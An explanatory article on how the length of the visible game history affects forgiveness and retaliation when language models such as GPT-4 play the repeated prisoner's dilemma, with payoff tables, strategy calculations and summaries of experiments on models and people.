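# How the length of the visible history affects forgiveness when language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma

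## The repeated game, the visible history and what counts as forgiveness

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. A player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same pair plays many rounds, each player can respond to a partner's earlier defection by defecting (retaliation), and can also go back to cooperating (forgiveness).

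In recent years researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play this repeated game. A model's only information about earlier rounds is what the experimenter writes into its prompt, so the experimenter decides how far back that information goes. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to expect that a model shown more of the past would forgive less, and reasons to expect that it would not. Classical game theory relies on long histories to explain how cooperation can last, since a player has to know what the partner did in order to reward or punish it. But the paper also cites a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues, in which people with too long a memory of the game cooperated less.

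### The game and its payoffs

Game theorists label the four possible payoffs with letters. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) used the numbers below in its prompts to three models. The player's own payoff comes first in each cell.

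| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 (R, R) | 0, 5 (S, T) |
| Player defects | 5, 0 (T, S) | 1, 1 (P, P) |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3; if the partner defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. Two players who both defect for this reason get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other earns each player 5 points over two rounds, less than the 6 from steady cooperation. Liu and colleagues use a larger scale, with 300 for T, 200 for R and 100 for P.

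### Four simple strategies

A strategy is a rule for choosing the next move based on the record of past rounds. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every later round. Always defect does not use the record. Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned T or R, and otherwise switches.

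The table shows how each of the four rules plays against a scripted opponent, meaning one whose moves the experimenter fixes by a rule. This opponent defects in rounds 3, 7 and 8. C stands for cooperation and D for defection. The bottom row shows an invented player that follows none of the four rules.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
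| Scripted opponent | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Tit for tat | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | D | D | C |
| Grim trigger | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | D | D |
| Invented player | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | D | C |

Tit for tat cooperates again one round after the opponent does, while grim trigger never cooperates again. Win-stay lose-shift keeps defecting in rounds 5 to 7 because defecting against a cooperator earns it 5 points, and it tries cooperation in round 8 only because mutual defection in round 7 earned it 1 point.

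### How a model plays

In these experiments the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. To get a move for round 7, the experimenter's program sends a new prompt with the rules, a record of some earlier rounds and a request for a move. It then reads the answer, calculates the payoffs, adds the round to its log and builds the next prompt. The history window, k, is the number of most recent rounds that the program copies from the log into the prompt.

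Suppose a model has played the first six moves of the invented player. With k = 2, its prompt for round 7 might read:

```
You are playing a repeated game with the same player.
Both cooperate: 3 points each. Both defect: 1 point each.
If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.
The most recent 2 rounds:
Round 5: you Defect (5), other player Cooperate (0)
Round 6: you Cooperate (3), other player Cooperate (3)
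This is round 7. Answer Cooperate or Defect.
```

With k = 5 the rules and the request stay the same, and the record grows:

```
The most recent 5 rounds:
Round 2: you Cooperate (3), other player Cooperate (3)
Round 3: you Cooperate (0), other player Defect (5)
Round 4: you Defect (5), other player Cooperate (0)
Round 5: you Defect (5), other player Cooperate (0)
Round 6: you Cooperate (3), other player Cooperate (3)
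```

The short record contains only the model's own defection, with nothing to explain it. The longer record also contains the opponent's earlier defection in round 3, which could give the model a reason to defect again. A defection stays visible for k rounds, so the one in round 3 drops out of the shorter record at round 6 and out of the longer one at round 9.

### Rounds played, rounds shown, format and ending

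Experimenters can vary the length of the game separately from the length of the visible history. Fontana and colleagues ran games of 100 rounds. Games ran up to 500 rounds in the work of Liu and colleagues, who report that most earlier studies stopped at ten or fewer. In a game that short, a window of 10 rounds and a window of 80 show the model the same moves, because at most nine rounds precede the last one. In a longer game, the two windows show the same moves through round 11, so the longer window can affect play only from round 12 onward.

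Liu and colleagues tested history windows of nine sizes: 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds. With a window of 0, the prompt shows no past rounds, so each round is in effect a separate game. The prompt also states the window size, so prompts for different windows already differ by that number in the first round, before there is any history to show.

The form of the record can also affect what a player knows about earlier rounds. Fontana and colleagues list both moves and both payoffs for every visible round, followed by totals of each player's cooperations, defections and points. They added the point totals after Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had trouble adding up the scores. Their sample prompt for round 7 shows five of the six rounds played, and its totals also add up to five moves per player, so they include nothing older than the window. Totals over the whole game would still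 count an old defection after its round had left the list. A summary such as "the other player has defected once" would do the same, but it would omit the order of events, which a player needs in order to know who defected first. Liu and colleagues use a shorter list, with the code A0 for cooperation and A1 for defection, followed by the payoff.

What the experimenter tells the model about the end of the game matters just as much. Fontana and colleagues tell the model that there will be 100 rounds and which round it is in. This gives a strictly self-interested player a reason to defect throughout. No round follows the last one, so both players defect there. Cooperating in round 99 therefore can't lead to cooperation in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) make the same point about their own games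 of known length in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*. A defection in such a game, particularly near the end, is not necessarily a failure to forgive.

Liu and colleagues instead tell their models that after each round there is a 99% chance of another, a figure called the continuation probability. With the payoffs in the table and a partner that plays grim trigger, a player that always cooperates can expect 3 points a round for an average of 100 rounds, or 300 points. A player that defects now gets 5 points at once and then 1 point a round for an expected 99 rounds, or 104 points. Cooperating with a grim trigger player earns at least as much as defecting when the continuation probability is at least (T − R) / (T − P), which is one half with the payoffs in the table and also with 300, 200 and 100. A stated 99% is far above that threshold, so the chance of the game ending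 does not justify a model's defection in that experiment. *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say*, an article from 404 Media, reports that researchers who told models the likelihood of the game ending in each round found that it influenced each model differently.

### Measuring forgiveness

Fontana and colleagues describe a player by five measures taken from earlier work on the game. The right-hand column gives the invented player's scores over its ten rounds.

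| Measure | Formula | Invented player |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | 1 if the player is not the first to defect, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Forgiving | forgiven defections / (opponent's defections + penalties) | 1/4 or 3/4 |
| Retaliatory | reactions / provocations | 2/3 |
| Troublemaking | uncalled defections / occasions to provoke | 1/6 |
| Emulative | copied moves / (N − 1), where N is the number of rounds | 7/9 |

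The invented player is nice because the opponent defected first, in round 3. For retaliation, a provocation is an "uncalled" defection by the opponent, one that follows a cooperative move by the player. All three of the opponent's defections qualify. The player defects immediately after those in rounds 3 and 8 but cooperates after the one in round 7, so it reacts to two of the three provocations. Troublemaking measures the player's own uncalled defections. The player had six chances to make one, in rounds 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 10, because the opponent had cooperated in the round before each, and it did so only in round 5. The emulative score measures how often the player's move matches the opponent's previous one, and only rounds 5 and 8 fail to match.

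Forgiveness is harder to score because the formula doesn't define a "forgiven defection". The denominator is the opponent's three defections plus a penalty for each time the opponent defected, then tried to make peace by cooperating, and the player went on defecting. This happens once, when the opponent cooperates in round 4 and the player defects again in round 5, so the denominator is 4. The numerator is the number of forgiven defections. If the player must cooperate in the very next round, only the defection of round 7 counts, and the score is 1/4. If any later return to cooperation is enough, all three count, and the score is 3/4. Fontana and colleagues give tit for tat as an example of a forgiving strategy, which supports the looser reading, because tit for tat would score zero under the strict one.

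Round 5 also shows that the measures overlap. The player's second defection in a row counts as a penalty in the forgiveness score and as an unprovoked defection in the troublemaking score. It could equally be continued retaliation for round 3, so a player that is slow to forgive can look like a troublemaker.

Other researchers take the strict view. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts a defection as forgiven if the player cooperates in the next turn, and divides the number of forgiven defections by the opponent's total defections, with no penalties. The invented player scores 1/3. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) expresses the same idea as a probability. It describes a player by p, the chance of cooperating after the partner has cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the partner has defected. It calls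 q forgiveness. Written as (p, q), always defect is (0, 0) and tit for tat is (1, 0). Tit for tat therefore has no forgiveness by this measure, although it stops retaliating as soon as the partner cooperates. Generous tit for tat has a q above zero because it sometimes cooperates after a defection.

Cooperating when a partner defects can count as forgiveness, but *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) calls the frequency of doing so the "exploitability rate". The paper measures this rate only against an opponent that always defects. It measures retaliation against a random opponent and troublemaking against one that always cooperates. Readers therefore need to know how forgiveness was defined and which opponent the model played to interpret a forgiveness rate.

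### Why a cooperation rate is not enough

Many experiments report only a cooperation rate, the share of all moves that are cooperative, but players with the same rate can respond to defection differently. The invented player and tit for tat each cooperated in seven of ten rounds against the same opponent. The invented player did not retaliate for one defection, but after another it kept defecting even though the opponent had cooperated again. Tit for tat retaliated immediately for every defection and always cooperated after the opponent had cooperated.

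A little arithmetic shows how the difference disappears. Let d be the share of earlier rounds in which the partner defected. From the second round on, a player's cooperation rate is

(1 − d) × p + d × q

where p and q are now the observed frequencies. Here d is 3/9. The invented player has p = 5/6 and q = 1/3, tit for tat has p = 1 and q = 0, and both come to 6/9.

Self-play, in which a model meets a copy of itself, makes the problem worse. If neither copy ever defects, d is zero and q drops out of the sum. Two grim trigger players cooperate in every round, and so do two players that would never retaliate. The forgiveness formula of Fontana and colleagues gives zero divided by zero in both cases. Several of the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested reached 100% cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at every window from one round to 80, but that score doesn't show how those models would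 treat a partner that defected.

A fall in the cooperation rate is ambiguous too. In a long game between copies of a model, the partner defects as often as the model does, so d is one minus the cooperation rate, and the rate settles at q / (1 − p + q). If a model cooperates 99% of the time after cooperation (p) and 10% of the time after defection (q), the rate is about 91%. If p falls to 90% and q stays at 10%, the rate drops to 50%. It also drops to 50% if p stays at 99% and q falls to 1%. The model has become less forgiving only in the second case. In the first, it defects more often after its partner cooperates, and because it still rarely cooperates after a defection, each new defection tends to lead to more.

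Against an opponent that always defects, d is one and the cooperation rate equals q. A high q is then ambiguous, because a player that forgives every defection and a player that cannot read the record make the same moves. When Fontana and colleagues left the full record in view, Llama 2 went back to cooperating with such an opponent, so it would count as highly forgiving on the strict definition. However, they regard steady defection as the only logical response to that opponent, and they suspect that the model had trouble using a long prompt.

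An opponent that defects once and always cooperates afterwards is more informative. Grim trigger never cooperates with it again, tit for tat retaliates once and then resumes cooperating, and a player that always cooperates doesn't react. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 against such an opponent.

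## What a limited window does to simple strategies

The effect of the history window is easiest to see in players that follow a fixed rule, because two games can differ only in the number of rounds the player sees. A longer window makes some of these players slower to forgive and others quicker. The examples below are calculations, not experimental results, and use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 unless otherwise noted.

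### Grim trigger with a short window

Grim trigger needs the full history, but a player that sees only the last k rounds can follow a version of it in which it defects if any of the partner's visible moves is a defection and otherwise cooperates. If the partner defects only in round 3, that defection stays in view for k rounds, so the player punishes for k rounds and then forgives.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
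|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Player, k = 1 | C | C | C | D | C | C | C | C | C |
| Player, k = 2 | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| Player, k = 5 | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D | C |

Against this partner, each extra round the player can see delays forgiveness by one round. The effect is much more abrupt when two copies of the player play each other. Suppose A and B both follow the rule and A defects by mistake in round 3.

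| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, k = 1 | C | C | D | C | D | C | D | C |
| B, k = 1 | C | C | C | D | C | D | C | D |
| A, k = 2 | C | C | D | C | D | D | D | D |
| B, k = 2 | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |

With k = 1, the rule is tit for tat. B retaliates in round 4, A retaliates in round 5, and they keep alternating, which earns each of them an average of 2.5 points a round. With k = 2, B is still punishing A's slip in round 5 when A starts punishing B's retaliation, so both defect. From then on, each always sees a recent defection by the other, so both keep defecting and earn 1 point each a round.

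In this game, any window longer than two rounds, even one of 80, produces the same moves as k = 2. But a longer window does make mutual defection harder to leave. Under the rule, each player must see the other cooperate k times in a row before both can cooperate again. The two must therefore cooperate by mistake at least 2k times in total, which is 4 times with a two-round window and 160 with an 80-round window.

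So far the player has looked only at its partner's moves. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) defines grim trigger differently. Under its definition, the player cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects, which requires only one round of memory. After the partner defects in round 3, this player defects in round 4. In round 5 it sees its own defection from round 4 and defects again, and the same happens in every later round, so it never forgives even with a single round in view. A language model whose prompt lists both players' moves could follow either version.

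A player with two rounds in view can also be more lenient than tit for tat. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) describes both "two-tits-for-tat", which is the rule in the tables with k = 2, and "tit-for-two-tats", which defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds. When two players follow tit-for-two-tats and one slips, the other keeps cooperating.

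### A rule based on the share of defections

Another player defects when more than 20% of its partner's visible moves are defections. If the partner fills the window with cooperation and then defects once, that defection is half of the visible moves at k = 2, so the player punishes it for two rounds. At k = 10 it is only a tenth, so the player keeps cooperating.

If two copies of this player play each other and one defects once by mistake, both end up defecting permanently at k = 2 but continue cooperating at k = 10. The longer window preserves cooperation here, whereas it had the opposite effect for windowed grim trigger.

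The timing of the slip also matters. In round 4 the player sees only three past rounds, whatever its window, so a defection in round 3 is a third of the record. A player with k = 10 would retaliate in rounds 4 and 5 but stop in round 6, because the defection is then exactly 20% of what it sees.

A long run of defections reverses the effect of the window. The last two columns of the table are for a partner that cooperates for 40 rounds, defects for 40, and then cooperates again.

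| Rounds in view | Rounds of punishment for one isolated defection | Defections before the player first retaliates | Cooperative rounds before the player forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 80 | 0 | 11 | 64 |

With 80 rounds in view, the partner's first 40 rounds of renewed cooperation only replace older cooperative moves, so 40 of the 80 visible moves are still defections. The defections then start to drop out of view, and after another 24 rounds, or 64 in total, 16 are left, which is 20% of the visible moves. With the full history in view, no defection ever drops out, and the partner has to cooperate for 120 rounds before its 40 defections make up only 20% of the record.

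The player with the long window thus tolerates more defections at first but then keeps punishing its partner for longer. It would seem more forgiving than the same player with a short window if tested with a single defection, but less forgiving if tested with a long run of them.

### How much forgiveness cooperation can withstand

A partner that expects forgiveness may do better by defecting, so game theorists ask how forgiving a player can be before this happens.

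The threshold from the previous section applies to the least forgiving case, grim trigger with the full history, where defecting is unprofitable if the continuation probability is at least one half. Against a player with a limited window, the partner can also defect once and then cooperate through k rounds of punishment until its defection drops out of view. It gains 2 points from the defection, then loses 3 points in each round of punishment, getting 0 instead of 3. With k = 1, this is profitable unless the continuation probability is at least two thirds. With k = 2, a probability of about 0.46 is enough to make it unprofitable, but deterring a partner that would keep defecting still requires one half. A two-round window therefore sustains cooperation under the same condition as the full history. A longer window extends the punishment without lowering the continuation probability that cooperation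 needs.

Generous tit for tat always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. In a very long game, the highest q that leaves the partner nothing to gain by defecting is

q = min{1 − (T − R) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P)}

The first term covers a partner that defects once. The partner gains T − R, or 2 points, and then loses R − S, or 3 points, if the player retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − q. It breaks even at q = 1/3. The second term covers a partner that always defects. It gets 5 points when the player forgives and 1 point otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4q. This average equals the 3 points from steady cooperation when q = 1/2. The smaller value is the limit, so the player can forgive at most one defection in three. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both terms equal one half.

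This much generosity is enough to end the alternating retaliation between copies of tit for tat. After a slip, each player in turn retaliates with probability 2/3, so the slip leads to two further defections on average instead of an endless series. The philosopher Patrick Grim cites Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 finding that generous tit for tat wins out over tit for tat in simulated populations with random errors. Stewart and Plotkin, in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), likewise found that generous strategies, which forgive defecting opponents, dominate in all but the smallest evolving populations.

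Glynatsi and colleagues extended the limit on generosity to longer memories. They studied a version of the game in which a player who cooperates gives up c points to give its partner b points. Setting c = 1 and b = 2 and adding one point to every payoff gives the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0. They considered players that respond only to the number of defections among the partner's last n moves. To sustain full cooperation, such a player must always cooperate when it sees no defections, and each defection it sees must lower its probability of cooperating by at least c / (nb).

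With c = 1 and b = 2, a player at this limit responds to a single defection with an expected one half of a retaliation, whatever the window length. The defection stays in view for n rounds, and the player retaliates in each with probability c / (nb), so the expected number of retaliations is n × c / (nb) = c / b. The partner loses c on average, exactly what it gained by defecting. However, the probability that the player cooperates in any one of those rounds rises with the window, from 50% when n = 1 to 75% when n = 2, 95% when n = 10 and about 99.4% when n = 80. A researcher who counted a defection as forgiven whenever the player cooperated in the next round would therefore report a steep rise in forgiveness, although the total punishment had not changed.

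Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated populations in which players remember one, two or three rounds and copy more successful players. Longer memory led to more cooperation. The benefit was much smaller among players that only counted the partner's cooperative moves than among players that could also respond to their timing.

### Long memory against a short-memory opponent

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a short-memory opponent when the two repeat the same game indefinitely. Whatever strategy the long-memory player uses, some short-memory strategy would give both players exactly the same scores.

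Call the short-memory player X and the long-memory player Y. Let H₀ be the recent rounds that both take into account and H₁ the older rounds that only Y takes into account. X's move depends on H₀ alone. Once H₀ is given, Y's use of H₁ can't be coordinated with what X is about to do, and from X's side it works like a random number generator. Averaging over the older histories gives the equivalent short-memory strategy:

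P(y | H₀) = Σ P(y, H₁ | H₀), summed over all H₁

where y is Y's move. Suppose that Y plays tit-for-two-tats and X ignores the record and cooperates at random half the time. After a defection by X, there is a 50% chance that X's move before it was also a defection, so Y cooperates half the time. X would score the same against a player that always cooperated after cooperation and cooperated with probability 1/2 after defection, looking at one round only.

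However, the equivalent strategy depends on the opponent. If X cooperates 90% of the time, then Y forgives 90% of its defections, and a one-round player would need a q of 0.9 to match that. No single value of q matches Y against both opponents. The proof therefore doesn't rule out that long memory could help a player that uses one strategy against several different opponents. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) found that it can.

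The proof also holds the short-memory player's strategy fixed. When a model plays a copy of itself, a longer history window lengthens both players' memories. After a slip, two copies of windowed grim trigger scored 2.5 points a round with k = 1 and 1 point with k = 2. Press and Dyson's result is consistent with this drop, because neither player kept the shorter memory. The result therefore gives no reason to expect self-play to be unaffected by the window.

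### People who see zero to four past encounters

Evolutionary models disagree about whether longer memory raises cooperation, and few researchers had tested the question on people, who remember more than the experimenter shows them. In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put 368 students at Beijing Normal University into 46 groups of eight and paired them at random within their groups in each of 150 rounds. The students did not know which of the other seven they were facing, so their own memories were of little use. The screen showed them both players' moves from the pair's last L encounters, with L ranging from 0 to 4 depending on the session.

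The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The students knew that the game would stop at random between rounds 150 and 200, so they could not plan to defect in a known last round. With seven possible partners, each pair met about 21 times in 150 rounds.

Cooperation started at around 50% in every session and then dipped. When students saw no past encounters, it kept falling, to about 10%. In the other four sessions it recovered and ended above 50%. Over the second half of the game, cooperation was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two past encounters. Ma and colleagues take two to be the best memory length, but they report significantly more cooperation only in comparison with zero and four, so the case for two over one or three is weaker.

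The students' responses point to two opposing effects of a longer record. When the record showed only cooperation, students defected less often the longer it was, so a longer memory made mutual cooperation more stable. When it showed only defection, students returned to cooperation significantly more often when they saw one encounter than when they saw two, three or four. Ma and colleagues conclude that longer memory makes cooperation harder to re-establish. This is the closest their experiment comes to measuring forgiveness, but four defections in a row are stronger evidence against a partner than one, so a student whose attitude to defection hadn't changed could reasonably respond to them differently.

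Most pairs settled into either steady cooperation or steady defection and rarely left it. Between 70% and 80% of the students were conditional cooperators, meaning that they mostly cooperated with partners who had usually cooperated with them. Ma and colleagues model the chance that one conditional cooperator cooperates with another as

(n / L)^(αL) × (1 − σ^L)

where n is the number of the partner's cooperative moves in view. The first factor represents the lasting effect of defections and the second the growing stability of mutual cooperation. The values that fit the experiment best are α = 0.097 and σ = 0.30. If the partner has always cooperated, the formula gives a 70% chance of cooperation with one encounter in view, 91% with two and 99% with four. If the partner has cooperated half the time, the chance falls from 80% with two encounters to 76% with four.

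The model reproduces the peak at two, but Ma and colleagues fitted its two parameters to the same cooperation rates it is meant to explain. The model also cannot predict what happens with the longer windows that Liu and colleagues gave their models, because its equilibrium, the mix of player types at which cooperation settles, is stable only while αL is below 1. With the fitted α, that condition holds only for windows of at most ten encounters.

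## GPT-4 after a single defection, and later tests with the record in view

Akata and colleagues released their study of GPT-4 as a preprint in May 2023. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* added two more models and games against people. GPT-4 was the largest language model of its time, but newer models have long since replaced it, so its results are now historical. Unless noted, the numbers below come from the journal version.

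### Ten rounds against a one-time defector

The prompt specified that the game would last ten rounds. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0. The two options had neutral names, F and J. Each new prompt listed both players' choices and points in every earlier round, so the visible history grew from nothing in round 1 to nine rounds in round 10. GPT-4 answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was 0, so its answers varied little by chance.

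The scripted opponent defected in round 1 and cooperated in the other nine.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | D | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| GPT-4 | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | |
| Opponent's points | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4's points | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |

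GPT-4 retaliated in round 2 and never cooperated again. It lost no points by doing this. The next table compares its score with what other responses to the same opponent would earn.

| Response to the one-time defector | Player's points | Opponent's points | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in round 1, then always defect (GPT-4) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Retaliate once, then cooperate | 74 | 74 | 148 |
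| Always cooperate | 72 | 82 | 154 |
| Always defect | 95 | 5 | 100 |

GPT-4 earned 18 points more than a player that always cooperated would have. Its opponent earned 72 points fewer than it would have against such a player, so the two together earned 54 fewer.

### Retaliation or a habit of defecting

Results against two other scripted opponents help rule out the possibility that GPT-4 seems unforgiving in this game only because it defects in most games. The table shows how many times each model defected in ten rounds. The text-davinci models are older ones from OpenAI, and Claude 2 is from Anthropic.

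| Model | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent defects once | Opponent always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Claude 2 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude 2 defected against the one-time defector almost as often as GPT-4 did, but it also defected nine times against an opponent that always cooperated. GPT-4 never defected against that opponent or a copy of itself, so its defections were responses to the other player. Its cooperation in self-play did not show how it would treat a partner that defected.

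GPT-4's moves against these three opponents are exactly those of grim trigger. Its play against the constant defector rules out win-stay lose-shift, which would also defect nine times against the one-time defector. That rule would switch to defection after earning 0 in round 1, then keep defecting because it earned 10 each time. Against the constant defector, it would alternate and defect only five times, whereas GPT-4 defected nine times.

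GPT-4's games with Claude 2 fit grim trigger less well. In one of them, GPT-4 defected seven times and scored 43 points. That total is possible only if the two models both cooperated in one round (8 points), both defected in seven (35 points), and GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected in the other two. When the models switched roles as first and second player, Claude 2's nine defections and 68 points imply that GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected in three rounds. Grim trigger would do so only once. GPT-4 therefore either took longer to retaliate or briefly went back to cooperating, and the totals don't show which. Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 shifts permanently to defection after a single bad experience, which is true of its game with the one-time defector but not of every game they ran.

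### Which prompts restored cooperation

Akata and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt explained GPT-4's reluctance to forgive. They changed the order and names of the options, and presented the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. In all but two of these variants, both using coins, GPT-4 and the one-time defector both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds. A player that forgave immediately would have reached 90%. Other checks added a cover story, gave GPT-4 an explicit goal, described the payoffs in words or made the game longer. Akata and colleagues conclude that no particular feature of the prompt explained the reluctance, though the two exceptions suggest that wording had some influence.

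GPT-4 might also have failed to notice that its opponent had gone back to cooperating. Researchers tested this by telling it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. This made GPT-4 less cooperative. It now defected in the first round as well as the other nine, which raised its score from 90 to 95.

A different hint had the opposite effect. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it started cooperating again. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had found in 2012 that people also forgive more readily when they know this. If GPT-4 retaliated only once and then cooperated to the end, it would have scored 74 points, 16 fewer than without the hint, and the opponent would have scored 64 more. The old defection was still in the prompt, so its presence there was not enough to keep GPT-4 defecting.

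The researchers also asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They developed this method for another game, Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which one. GPT-4 could predict a partner that alternated between the options, but only began to alternate itself when it had to make the prediction first. In the prisoner's dilemma, 195 people each played ten rounds against GPT-4, either with or without this step. The prediction step slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no detectable difference to people's scores. A higher cooperation rate doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 forgave more.

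### How well "unforgiving" fits GPT-4

A ten-round game can't distinguish a player that never forgives from one that forgives slowly. After a defection in round 1, only nine moves remain, so grim trigger looks the same as a rule that punishes for nine rounds and then forgives, or as windowed grim trigger with nine or more rounds in view. The test does rule out some milder rules. For example, a player that defects when more than 20% of its opponent's visible moves are defections would have cooperated again from round 6. With a threshold below 11%, though, it would still have been defecting in round 10, when the opponent's one defection made up a ninth of the record. GPT-4's reluctance to forgive in the longer games makes slow forgiveness less likely, but no finite game can exclude it.

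GPT-4 also knew when the game would end. Akata and colleagues accept that its continued defection was the equilibrium policy for such a game, meaning that neither player could gain by being the only one to abandon constant defection, but they object that it reduced the two players' combined score. They also doubt that GPT-4 reasoned backwards from the last round, because it did not change its behaviour in that round or when they varied the chance of another round. The games with cooperative partners support this doubt. GPT-4 cooperated with the constant cooperator in all ten rounds, whereas a player following the equilibrium policy would have defected from the start. Defecting in only the last round would have earned GPT-4 2 extra points without any risk of retaliation.

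Another difficulty is that the scripted opponent never retaliates. By round 4, GPT-4 could see from the record that the opponent had cooperated even after GPT-4 defected against it. From then on, GPT-4 could have been exploiting a harmless partner rather than punishing it for round 1. An opponent that defected in round 1 and then played tit for tat would make a better test, because refusing to forgive would lower GPT-4's score. GPT-4's sequence of one cooperation and nine defections would score 50 points against it, while steady cooperation would score 72.

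GPT-4 always saw the full history, so the defection in round 1 was visible at every later move. With a history window of one round, GPT-4 would have chosen its round 3 move seeing only round 2, in which the opponent cooperated and GPT-4 defected. It should then have cooperated if it was reacting to the old defection, and kept defecting if it was repeating its own last move or exploiting the opponent.

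### Five-round games between GPT-4 players

Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had a later version of GPT-4 play another GPT-4 player for five rounds. The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0 dollars. The prompt showed all earlier choices and payoffs, and the model explained its reasoning before each move. Guo told each player to pretend to be a human who cared about maximising payoffs, thinking strategically, and being either fair or selfish. He ran 100 games for each of the three possible pairings of fair and selfish players.

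Two "fair" players cooperated in 99.4% of their moves, a fair player and a selfish one in 18.9%, and two selfish players in 9.1%. The next table shows how often each type cooperated after each result of the previous round, with two fixed rules for comparison.

| Previous round | Selfish GPT-4 | Fair GPT-4 | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 62.9% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
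| Only the partner defected | 5.2% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Only the player itself defected | 10.4% | 75.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Both defected | 8.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |

Guo interprets the low cooperation rates after mutual defection as the same difficulty in recovering that Akata and colleagues found. But tit for tat also defects after mutual defection, so these rates alone don't show that a player is unforgiving. The third row is more informative because it includes cases in which the player has retaliated and the partner has gone back to cooperating. In that situation, the fair player usually cooperated again. GPT-4 faced it eight times in the ten-round game with the one-time defector and defected every time.

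The third row also includes cases in which the player defected first and was not punished. The selfish player usually defected in round 1, so a low rate may mean that it was exploiting its opponent. The fair player almost always cooperated in round 1 and after mutual cooperation, so most of its defections were probably retaliation. Its 75% is therefore a better sign of forgiveness, although the standard error implies only about 36 cases.

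The rates also show why two selfish players rarely recovered from mutual defection. If they chose independently, at least one would cooperate after about 17% of rounds of mutual defection, but both would do so after only 0.8%. When only one cooperated, the other would cooperate in response about one time in ten, and by then the first would usually have gone back to defecting. In these games, both players defected in 84% of rounds.

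Knowing when the game would end doesn't explain the results well here either. Pairs of fair players mostly kept cooperating in round 5, when their choices could no longer affect a later round. Guo attributes this partly to errors of judgement, such as believing that defecting would make the other player defect in the same round.

### Tournaments in which the ending is uncertain

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran the tournaments described in the 404 Media article, in which matches had no known final round. Language models played against each other and against ten fixed strategies, including tit for tat, grim trigger and a player that chose at random. After every round, the match ended with a probability that the prompt gave as 10%, 25% or 75%. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each tournament had five phases, and more successful players gained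 copies in the next phase, so the mix of opponents changed.

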